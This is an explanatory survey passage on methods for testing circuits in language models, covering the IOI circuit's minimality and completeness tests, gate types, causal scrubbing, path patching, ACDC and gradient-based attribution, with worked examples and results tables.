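
| Removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 |
| Name movers | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| Induction heads, including fuzzy ones | 0.97 |
| Duplicate token heads, including the fuzzy one | 0.60 |
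| Previous token heads | 1.31 |

Without the S-inhibition heads, the circuit gives the two names nearly equal logits. Removing all three name movers reduces the logit difference much less because the backup heads remain in the circuit.

The table lists the intact circuit's logit difference as 2.62 instead of the 3.10 from the faithfulness test, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The table also casts some doubt on the completeness results. Without the name movers, the full model has a logit difference of about 3.4, while the table gives 2.11 for the circuit. That would be a gap of about 1.3, more than a third of the full model's score, although Wang and colleagues describe the gaps for whole classes as small. Even if the table understates the circuit's logit difference by 0.48 throughout, the gap would be about 0.8.

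### How much the choice of K weakens the test

Each head can be tested with 2^25, or about 34 million, sets K, and it passes if any one of them succeeds. The more sets a researcher tries, the more likely an irrelevant head is to pass by chance. The risk is greatest for small scores. Suppose the effect of removing head 9.0 varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 prompts, the average would have a standard error of 0.035, almost as large as the measured effect of 0.04. The table of results gives no error margins.

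A useful control would be to add a random head from outside the circuit, search just as hard for a K that makes it matter, and measure its score. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison, so it is hard to know whether 1% is more than an irrelevant head would score.

A different problem arises with head 9.6, whose K consists of the other two name movers, 9.9 and 10.0. Removing 9.6 after them raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although path patching found that this head normally promotes the right name. It still passes, with a score of about 6%, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. This is partly deliberate, because the circuit is meant to include parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. With 9.6, the logit difference probably rises because the remaining heads compensate. A passing score therefore shows that a head affects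 the result, but doesn't confirm the role the researchers gave it.

Testing one part at a time can also miss unnecessary parts that cancel each other out. Niels and Iván describe a model in which part A solves the task alone. A second part always outputs +1, a third always outputs −1, and the model adds all three outputs. Removing either constant alone ruins the answer, so all three parts pass the minimality test with K empty. But removing both doesn't change the answer, and A alone is just as faithful and complete.

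The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the two constants count as one part, that part always outputs 0 and fails the test. The same example shows that a high incompleteness score doesn't always mean something is missing. A circuit made of A and +1 gives wrong answers, so it counts as incomplete, but removing the +1 makes it complete.

In larger models, researchers may not find any head that matters on its own. Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time from the circuits that let Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B label sentences from examples. Removing the most important head lowered the model's margin for the right label by only 0.14 nats (units of log-probability) in Qwen and 0.09 in Llama.

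The heads still matter as groups. In Llama, Gao and Gao removed 24 heads they call brakes, which lower the score of the label that appeared most recently. Removing them raised the margin by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads, although no single brake had an effect larger than 0.12. They describe such groups as populations and do not claim a minimal list of heads. They note that they did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the test, in which a head could become important once others are removed.

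### Removing the circuit itself

Later studies often skip the search over subsets and test only the extreme case in which K is the whole circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain that results based on too few subsets can be unreliable. Arora and colleagues use a score that they take from Marks and colleagues:

completeness score = (F(M ∖ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

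As in normalised faithfulness, ∅ is the empty circuit. The ideal score is 0, meaning the model without the circuit does no better than the empty circuit. The numerator is the gap from the original test when K = C, except that it keeps its sign. In the OR example, C1 alone gets the worst score, 1, because the model works perfectly without it. C1 and C2 together score 0.

Other papers reverse the scale. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a "kill" score, which reaches 1 when removing the circuit has the same effect as patching every component under study. With the same measure and baseline, this equals 1 minus the score above. Bayat Makou and colleagues also treat 1 as the ideal, so a completeness of 0.998 is excellent in their paper but very poor by Arora and colleagues' formula.

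Circuits often do well on this test. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed each of their 75 token-copying circuits, accuracy fell to 0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. In the specially trained models of *Circuit Condensation*, removing the IOI circuit reduced median accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Removing random parts instead left accuracy at 98%.

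The test can also show what the model falls back on. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", after which it usually answered that 3+3 is 7. They then replaced the outputs of six heads with those heads' outputs on prompts with ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model answered every sum with ordinary addition. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

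However, a circuit can pass by including just one part that the model needs. Knocking out GPT-2 small's first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI. A circuit consisting only of that MLP would therefore score below 0, even though it doesn't explain how the model chooses a name. Researchers therefore also need to report faithfulness, a test that this circuit would fail.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

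Chen and colleagues explain more generally why faithfulness and removal tests find different gaps. They treat each place where several parts feed into a later one as one of three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the later part needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs' separate effects add up.

Suppose a gate has two inputs, each with a value of 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Changing one input has these effects on the gate's output:

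| Gate | Noising: corrupt one input in a normal run | Denoising: restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising therefore reveals all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising reveals all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates.

Search methods differ in how much of an OR gate they find. A greedy noising search removes inputs one at a time and keeps each removal that does no harm. At an OR gate, it drops the first input it tries, and the second then becomes essential and stays. The search therefore finds only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of testing. This is one reason why repeated searches can return different circuits. Gradient methods score every input in the intact model, where neither input to the OR gate appears to matter, so they can miss both.

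The same reasoning gives the smallest circuit that could pass each test:

| Test | AND gates | OR gates | ADDER gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | All inputs | Any one input | All inputs |
| Removing the circuit | Any one input | All inputs | All inputs |

A circuit that passes both tests must include every input of every gate, at least in this idealised setting. Chen and colleagues therefore run a noising search and a denoising search and compare the results. They label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. The two searches have to be equally strict, because if one uses a higher threshold, it will miss some ADDER edges, which then look like AND or OR edges.

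In the circuits they extracted, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often linked paths with different functions that the model needed together. The IOI results fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues searched by noising and found the backup heads only after knocking out the name movers, which made the backups necessary. The heads that detect the repeated name behave more like inputs to an AND gate. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that most of these heads look unimportant when restored one at a time in an ABC run.

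Real heads rarely fit one gate exactly. For example, one head often compensates only partly for the loss of another, which puts the pair between OR and ADDER. The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. If there were more gates in between, a later OR could hide the effect of an earlier AND.

### Comparing the circuit with random ones

Neither of the original tests specifies how small a gap or how large an effect has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace them with statistical tests that don't require a search over subsets. They define circuits by their edges and use activations from prompts with different names for IOI. Their three strictest tests are:

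- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to have the higher score. To pass, the circuit should come out ahead on roughly 40% to 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** After the researcher removes the circuit, the scores of what is left should be statistically unrelated to the scores of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To find out what irrelevant edges do, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the change. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI, and required each real edge to have a larger effect than 90% of the random ones.

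They applied these tests to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

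The docstring circuit passes the minimality test according to the main text but not according to the appendix. The IOI circuit fails all three tests, though some of these failures are more informative than others.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. The IOI circuit recovers less than the full logit difference on average, so its failure isn't surprising.

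The independence test gave a p-value of 0.01 for IOI, which is evidence that the rest of the model, outside the circuit, still carries some information related to the full model's performance. This does not necessarily mean that the circuit is missing a way to choose between names, because the place and object in a prompt also affect the full model's score and could affect the score of the rest of the model in the same way. Passing would not rule out a problem either, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss one.

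Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, starting with the least important, with little effect on faithfulness. For the greater-than circuit, the figure was about 50%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the minimality results of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads instead of edges and could knock out other heads first. An edge that carries the output of a backup head may do nothing in the intact circuit but matter once the name movers are knocked out. Shi and colleagues' test would, by design, count such an edge as unnecessary.

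The IOI circuit did better on two less demanding tests. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. The circuit is therefore far from arbitrary, even though it is incomplete and contains unnecessary edges.

In the removal test, replacing the activations of the entire model did less damage than replacing those of the IOI circuit alone, which shouldn't happen if damage grows with the number of parts removed. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially when the replacement activations come from another prompt.

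### Proving that nothing can be removed

The word "minimal" can mean several things even when the faithfulness test is fixed. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades, using a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Its six parts compute:

- v1: x2
- v2 and v3: x1
- v4 and v5: x1 XOR x2 (1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1)
- v6: always 0

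The network combines all six outputs with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x2 for every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
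| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

The locally minimal example has the same flaw as Niels and Iván's. Removing v2 or v3 alone breaks it, but removing both leaves v1, which works perfectly. Wang and colleagues' criterion is even weaker. Any locally minimal circuit meets it with K empty, and so do some circuits that aren't locally minimal, such as the two parallel circuits joined by OR. A researcher who requires any of the last three grades would have to remove one of the parallel circuits and lose completeness.

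If a circuit is small enough, a researcher can test every subset of its edges. *Circuit Condensation* did this for 19 circuits with at most 13 edges each, which took 5,952 tests. Eleven had no smaller faithful subset, and seven of the other eight had only one to three removable edges. Testing every subset was possible because the models had been through extra training to concentrate the behaviour. In the original versions of the models, the smallest comparable circuit had 68 edges, and therefore about 3 × 10^20 subsets, and the median was 416 edges.

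For larger circuits, Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The search goes through the parts once and removes each one that the circuit can lose without becoming unfaithful.

The usual IOI test does not meet this condition. Suppose a circuit counts as faithful if its logit difference is within 0.2 of the model's. The naive circuit passes with a gap of 0.1, while the full circuit, which contains all of the naive circuit's heads and 13 more, fails with a gap of 0.46. Negative name movers make such reversals likely because adding them lowers the logit difference.

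Hadad and colleagues avoid the problem by using a stricter definition of faithfulness. The circuit's output must stay close to the model's for every input in a continuous range, and for every replacement value that inputs in a range at least as wide could produce. This definition is monotonic under a further technical condition on how replacement values can combine. Software that proves properties of neural networks can check whether a circuit meets it without relying on a sample of prompts.

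They tested the approach on small image classifiers. Circuits from an ordinary search, which checked only sampled inputs, stayed faithful across the whole range of nearby inputs in 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger. But each proof took about 3 to 90 minutes, compared with less than a second for the ordinary search. Current verification software also can't handle state-of-the-art models.

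## Testing many paths at once

Wang and colleagues describe the IOI circuit as a set of connections between heads, but their three tests keep or remove the outputs of whole heads. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood Research, extended path patching to test the connections themselves. In the IOI study, researchers use path patching to search for important connections by changing one head's output along one route and looking for a large effect. In the extended version, they start with a hypothesis listing all the paths that matter for a behaviour, then disturb every other path at once. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

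### Giving each path its own input

In this method, a path runs from the model's input to its output. In each test, paths on the list receive the reference input, whose output the researcher wants to explain. All other paths receive a counterfactual input, such as another text from the same dataset.

The difficulty is that paths share parts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and skip connections that carry each layer's input past it:

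A(x) = f₀(x) + x
G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

A researcher might believe that f₁ ignores what f₀ writes. Changing f₀'s output wouldn't test this, because that output also goes straight to the end of the network. The solution is to copy every shared part, so that each part that reads from it has its own copy, and to continue back to the input. The network then has four separate inputs:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

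If all four are equal, the result is the same as before. To test the belief about f₁, the researcher changes only x₃.

In a numerical example, f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples its own. The reference input is 2 and the counterfactual input is 1. The original output is 3 × (4 + 2) + 4 + 2 = 24.

| Input changed | Path | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | Input → output | 23 | 1 |
| x₁ | Input → f₀ → output | 22 | 2 |
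| x₂ | Input → f₁ → output | 21 | 3 |
| x₃ | Input → f₀ → f₁ → output | 18 | 6 |
| All four | All paths | 12 | 12 |

Changing x₃ lowers the output by 6, so f₁ does use f₀'s output and the hypothesis is wrong. Replacing f₀'s output everywhere would have lowered the output by 8, because the change would also have affected the path through x₁.

When several paths are off the list, they all receive the same counterfactual input. Suppose three parts compute the same thing and a later part averages them. If all three receive the same counterfactual input, the average is a value the later part would normally receive on that input, whereas three different inputs might give an average that no real input would produce. Using the same input also allows paths that cancel each other to count as unimportant together. If f₀(x) is roughly −x, changing either x or f₀(x) alone has a large effect on their sum,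 but changing both has almost none.

### Average unexplained effect

Few hypotheses about a real model leave the output exactly unchanged, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how far each one falls short. They define:

- **Average unexplained effect (AUE):** the average distance between the model's normal output and its output when every unlisted path receives the counterfactual
- **Average total effect (ATE):** the average distance between the normal output and the output when every path receives the counterfactual
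- **Proportion explained:** 1 − AUE / ATE

The distance can be the absolute difference between two numbers or the KL divergence between two sets of predictions. In the example, the hypothesis that only x₃ is unimportant has an unexplained effect of 6 out of 12, so it explains 50%. An empty list explains 0%, and a list of every path explains 100% by definition. The score can be negative, because a mixture of two inputs can move the output further than a complete switch does.

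The IOI study's faithfulness score compares two averages, so errors with opposite signs can cancel. AUE avoids this by measuring a distance on each prompt before averaging. The average can still hide very large errors on a few prompts, so the paper suggests using the maximum instead where rare failures matter.

The denominator can also make the percentage explained misleading. If the distance is a difference in loss (the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability) and the model is usually confident and right, a counterfactual input makes the loss very high, so even a poor hypothesis explains nearly 100%. The loss from guessing uniformly might be a better comparison in that case.

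### Refining an account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard explanation of induction heads, in which a previous token head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the token to copy.

They studied a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Head 0.0 was the previous token head, and 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts and measured distance as the absolute change in loss at each token. They defined a score of 0% as the effect of giving the counterfactual to every path through the two induction heads, so the scores measure only what these heads do.

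Their first hypothesis followed the standard explanation. The induction heads' queries and values should depend only on the current token, through the skip connection, and their keys only on head 0.0. Together these claims explained just 28.2%, so the researchers added paths in three steps:

| Hypothesis | Paths added | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | – | 28.2% |
| Positional | Single tokens, through all the first-layer heads | 48.6% |
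| Long | The last few tokens, to the queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Final | The current token, to the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The positional paths account for several first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position. The outputs of these heads contain a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads could learn to use. Adding these paths raised the score from 64.1% to 86.2% for the values and from 48.7% to 72.6% for the queries. The score for the keys, where the added paths started at the previous token, barely improved. This suggested that the keys also depended on earlier tokens, and a window of three tokens worked well.

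To find the last group of paths, the researchers fixed one text, sampled many counterfactuals, and recorded whether the loss at each token went up or down. One article mentioned the "Newport Folk" festival and then the "Newport Jazz" festival. After the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk". The patched model was worse at induction, so its loss on "Jazz" was lower.

More often, the patched model did worse on names that had appeared before. The researchers concluded that head 1.5 also has a simpler behavior they call parroting, in which it raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Their figures for two subsets support this, since the long hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps but only 46% on repeated tokens in general. The same figures imply 44% for the full dataset instead of 55.2%, and the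 paper doesn't explain the difference.

The standard explanation therefore describes a real mechanism but misses most of what these heads do on ordinary text. Even the final hypothesis leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

### Why a perfect list can be incomplete

A hypothesis can explain 100% of the effect and still leave out parts that do the same job as the listed ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical parts. With five parts, listing any three gives an AUE of 0, because those three outvote the other two whatever input the two receive. Listing all five also gives an AUE of 0, but the researchers would normally prefer the shorter list.

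AUE therefore measures whether the listed paths are sufficient, but it doesn't test whether the list is complete. The IOI study's completeness test would reveal the omission, because knocking out two of the three listed voters would break the circuit but not the full model.

Several rules of thumb that usually agree could have the same effect as identical voters. If their combined output goes into a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid, most of them are enough to push the function's output close to its limit.

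### Causal scrubbing

A list of paths specifies where information travels but not what the information is. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a more general test, in which the researcher also states what each part of the model computes. If the hypothesis implies that a part computes the same value on two inputs, those inputs should be interchangeable for that part.

In one example, a model takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either is true. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can't do the same for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. If A actually passes on the size of the first number, the swap could change the result and show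 that the hypothesis is wrong. Path patching would miss this error, because the path from the first number to A is on the list and keeps its original input.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. Pick a random reference input and start at the model's output.
2. For each important part that feeds the current one, pick a random input on which that part should have the same value.
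3. For all the unimportant parts that feed the current one, pick a single random input and use their activations from it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important part, back to the model's input.

Path patching is the special case of causal scrubbing in which an important part may only use the reference input. It needs two inputs per test, whereas one causal scrubbing hypothesis combined up to 51. That hypothesis made three claims about a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the model's performance, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. More specific claims permit more swaps, so they are harder to satisfy.

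For induction heads, Redwood Research raised the score from 35% to 86% with changes similar to those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The two sets of percentages aren't comparable, because causal scrubbing compares average losses, in which errors can cancel, and Redwood Research ran this test only on text where induction was likely to help.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong hypothesis. It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, and, like the IOI study's faithfulness test, it can overrate a hypothesis that leaves out parts working against the behaviour.

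### Applying causal scrubbing to the IOI circuit

Alexandre Variengien, one of the IOI study's authors, used causal scrubbing to test the circuit's paths. He didn't specify what information each head carries, so he was in effect testing a list of paths. Paths in the circuit received the original prompt, while all others received a prompt from the same template with a different random subject and indirect object. Unlike an ABC prompt, this replacement still repeats a name.

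| Test | Logit difference | Share of the model's |
|---|---|---|
| IOI study's faithfulness test | 3.10 | 87% |
| Circuit's paths, passing through any MLPs | 1.85 | 50% |
| Circuit's paths, with only direct connections between its heads | 0.83 | 22% |

The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.1 in both of Variengien's tests. He suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 0.2, or 6 percentage points, which is too small for noise to explain the gap between 50% and 87%. The fall from 50% to 22% suggests that MLPs between the circuit's heads carry much of the signal, although the second test also changed which early paths were allowed.

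Variengien gave two reasons why his score was below 87%. He thought resampling does more damage here than replacing activations with means. He also pointed out that his test keeps only the circuit's connections, whereas the faithfulness test keeps whole head outputs, which can affect any later head.

Later results support the first reason more clearly. Zhang and colleagues and Miller and colleagues also found that resampling lowered the circuit's score. But Miller and colleagues got a higher score when they tested edges instead of nodes, so restricting the connections doesn't always lower the score. Its effect here may depend on the replacement prompts.

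Variengien concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and have no short description. The results lowered his confidence in the explanation, though not enough for him to seriously doubt the paper's claims.

It is also unclear what counts as a good score. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, called the IOI results mediocre. A few months after the release, one of the developers wrote that they didn't really know what such percentages meant. They proposed judging an explanation by what it helps researchers do, such as finding inputs on which the model fails.

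### The number of paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through one of 12 attention heads or skip them, then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the 12 layers, even without separating token positions or queries, keys and values.

All the paths that a hypothesis doesn't list share the same counterfactual input, so software can calculate their common parts once instead of running the model separately for every path. Causal scrubbing can reuse much less computation because it draws different inputs for different branches.

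Finding the right hypothesis is harder. For induction heads, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues relied on attention patterns and earlier knowledge. They also tried a simple automatic search on prompts where GPT-2 small completes a range of numbers, adding heads in order of their individual effects. Including all paths through two heads explained 72.8%, and eight heads explained 98.0%. But a list of heads doesn't show how they are connected, so later researchers have looked for ways to find the connections with less computation.

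### Single edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, search over edges, each of which connects one part directly to a later one. Their graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, because every part can read from every earlier part through the residual stream. Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and go through its parts from the output back to the input.
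2. For each edge into the current part, replace the signal on that edge with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Compare the model's predictions with the original ones, using KL divergence.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge corrupted permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

ACDC works backward through the model, as the IOI study does. Wang and colleagues test each path in an otherwise intact model, while ACDC keeps all the edges it has already rejected corrupted as it tests each new one, so its result can depend on the order of testing. ACDC also treats MLPs as separate parts, whereas a direct route in the IOI study can pass through them. It uses a fixed threshold to decide which edges to keep, instead of relying on a researcher's judgement about which heads stand out.

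A set of edges is less specific than a set of paths. Suppose heads *a* and *b* both feed head *c*, which feeds both *d* and the output. A researcher could list only the paths *a* → *c* → *d* → output and *b* → *c* → output. A circuit that keeps the edges for these two paths also includes *a* → *c* → output and *b* → *c* → *d* → output. But each test of a set of edges needs only an ordinary run with some signals replaced. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), ACDC's graph has become the standard way to represent a model in this kind of search.

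### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC still needs a separate run for each edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces these runs with the gradient estimate that Nanda proposed. The method scores every edge this way and keeps a chosen number of edges with the largest absolute scores.

This method estimates the effect of each edge without patching it. Because the estimate is linear, the scores of all the edges into a part add up exactly to that part's own score, although the real effects often don't add up this way.

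Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real edge patching on a small model that completes Python documentation and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27). For the edges with the largest errors, the effect levelled off as the signal moved towards its corrupted value, so the initial slope overestimated it. They recommend using gradients to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

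The estimate also can't use KL divergence, ACDC's original measure. The KL divergence between the model and itself is 0, its minimum, so its gradient there is also 0 and every edge would score 0. Syed and colleagues instead use measures such as the logit difference. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version by Hanna and colleagues that uses integrated gradients, the averaging over several steps explained earlier.

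Most automatic methods drop the token positions that the IOI study chose by hand, and include or exclude an edge at every position at once. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this changes which edges look important. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, its scores can cancel to a total near 0. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they ranked edges with and without this cancellation, and the top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%. Rankings from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%.

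Haklay and colleagues' method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections that carry information between positions inside a head. For example, it replaces the key at one word, recalculates the head's output exactly, and uses a gradient only to estimate how the new output affects the result. For prompts of different lengths, they group tokens by role, so that "war" in one prompt lines up with "Black Plague" in another.

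### Isolating one whole path

In the earlier linear toy network, patching the edge from *h* to *p* lowers the score by 2, but this doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the direct path from *p* to the output and how much comes from the path through *r*.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, separate these contributions by following a change along one path. For *h* → *p* → *r* → output, the calculation is:

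1. Remove *h*'s contribution from the input to *p*. The output of *p* falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1.
2. Add only this change to the original input of *r*. The output of *r* falls from 3 to 2, another change of −1.
3. Add only that change to the final score, which falls from 6 to 5.

The path's effect is therefore 1. At each step, only the next part on the path receives the change, and all other parts keep their original values. The researcher can also replace a contribution with its value on a counterfactual prompt instead of removing it. For a path that starts at the model's input, this replacement gives the same result as changing one input in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' expanded network. But IPE scores paths one at a time to find important ones, whereas their test changes all the unlisted paths together.

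IPE can't score all the paths either, so it builds them backwards from the output. It extends a partial path only if removing that path's contribution has an effect above a threshold. This assumes that a complete path never matters more than the partial path it extends, which can be false when inputs cancel. If a head receives +5 from one part of the model and −5 from another, removing the head's output may change nothing. The search then stops at that head, even though both paths through it have large effects.

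On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search found 97.5% of the original circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues report that it found too few edges in the larger model Qwen2.5, and they suspect that the extra layers create too many possible paths. They suggest a lower threshold, which would require testing more paths.

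## Using path patching on other tasks

Researchers have since applied path patching to arithmetic, to keeping track of objects, and to models about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. They changed many of its settings, so two papers that report "path patching" may describe quite different experiments.

### Code and teaching material

The code for all the IOI experiments is in Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, which its authors describe as a "one-time code drop". They recommend that newcomers use TransformerLens instead. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* works through several of the same experiments. According to the notebook, TransformerLens was also once called EasyTransformer. In 2024, Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a faster library that covers many of the ways to test a circuit.

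The IOI study is also used for teaching. In the video *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda goes through the paper with three of its authors. *Circuit Discovery*, a course page from David Bau's lab, uses IOI to teach path patching and circuit evaluation. The page simplifies some details, such as when it describes the backup name movers as active only after a knockout, although several also copy names in the intact model.

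The original description of path patching is in the preprint of the IOI paper. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) note in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that the conference version doesn't introduce the method.

In 2025, Ye and colleagues cited earlier work on the greater-than task, arithmetic and entity tracking as examples of what path patching and related techniques had helped to explain. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used path patching to compare IOI with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium.

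### Five studies

Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, also wrote the greater-than study with two participants in a Redwood programme called REMIX. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where it favours two-digit endings above 32. Seven attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence. MLPs 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years.

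Three other studies concern entity tracking, or keeping track of what is where. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B a list of the contents of seven boxes, with entries such as "The apple is in Box F", and had it complete "Box F contains the". The circuit is broadly similar to the IOI circuit. Three groups of heads pass on the position of the right entry in the list, and a final group uses that position to copy "apple" into the output.

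Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, added instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They found that models handle these instructions much like the original list, though with partly different heads. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, had models swap the contents of two boxes. Their evidence suggests that the models leave the original entries unchanged and apply the swap only when they answer.

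For off-by-one addition ("1+1=3"), Ye and colleagues found a circuit of 18 heads in Gemma-2 9B. Eight detect that the example answers are one too high, six transfer the +1 to the new sum, and four in the last two layers appear to weigh the two possible answers.

| Study | Model | Senders | Receivers | Second prompt | Score | Rule for keeping parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Heads and MLPs | Output, MLPs, values of heads | Start year ends in 01 | Probability of valid minus invalid years | No numerical rule |
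| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-7B | Heads | Output, queries and values of heads | Random objects, labels and question | Relative change in the answer's probability | Top 50, 10, 25 and 5 heads, then pruning |
| Ye and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B | Heads | Output, values of heads | Ordinary sums | Relative change in logit difference | Effect above 2% |
| Tang and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B | Heads | Output, queries and values of heads | Same sentences with new objects | Relative change in log-probability | Bend in the curve of ranked scores |
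| Oh and Demberg | Two Gemma and two Llama models | Heads | Output, queries and values of heads | Objects reassigned to boxes at random | Relative change in the answer's probability | Top 50, 50, 25, 10 and 10 heads, then pruning |

### Treating MLPs as parts of the circuit

Hanna and colleagues tested all 12 MLPs and all 144 heads as possible senders. If they had let direct routes pass through MLPs, as the IOI study does, a head's "direct" effect on the output would have included everything the later MLPs computed from the start year. They could then have found the heads that carry the year but missed the parts that compare it with other years.

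Hanna and colleagues also limited which parts of the model could respond to a change in the receiver, whereas the IOI study lets every later part respond. To find out what feeds MLP 10, they let the change travel from MLP 10 only to MLP 11 and the output, where they already knew MLP 10 mattered. Their scores therefore measure a part's effect through the circuit found so far, not through the whole model.

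Prakash and colleagues went back to including only attention heads in their circuit, because they mainly wanted to know how information moves between words. They left every MLP intact when they tested the circuit.

### Choosing the second prompt

The greater-than task has many right answers, so a difference between two logits doesn't suit it. Hanna and colleagues instead summed the probabilities of the years after the start year and subtracted the probabilities of the rest. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on average on this measure. For the second prompt, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. If the original start year is 1732, a part of the model that normally promotes years after 1732 then promotes years after 1701, many of which are wrong.

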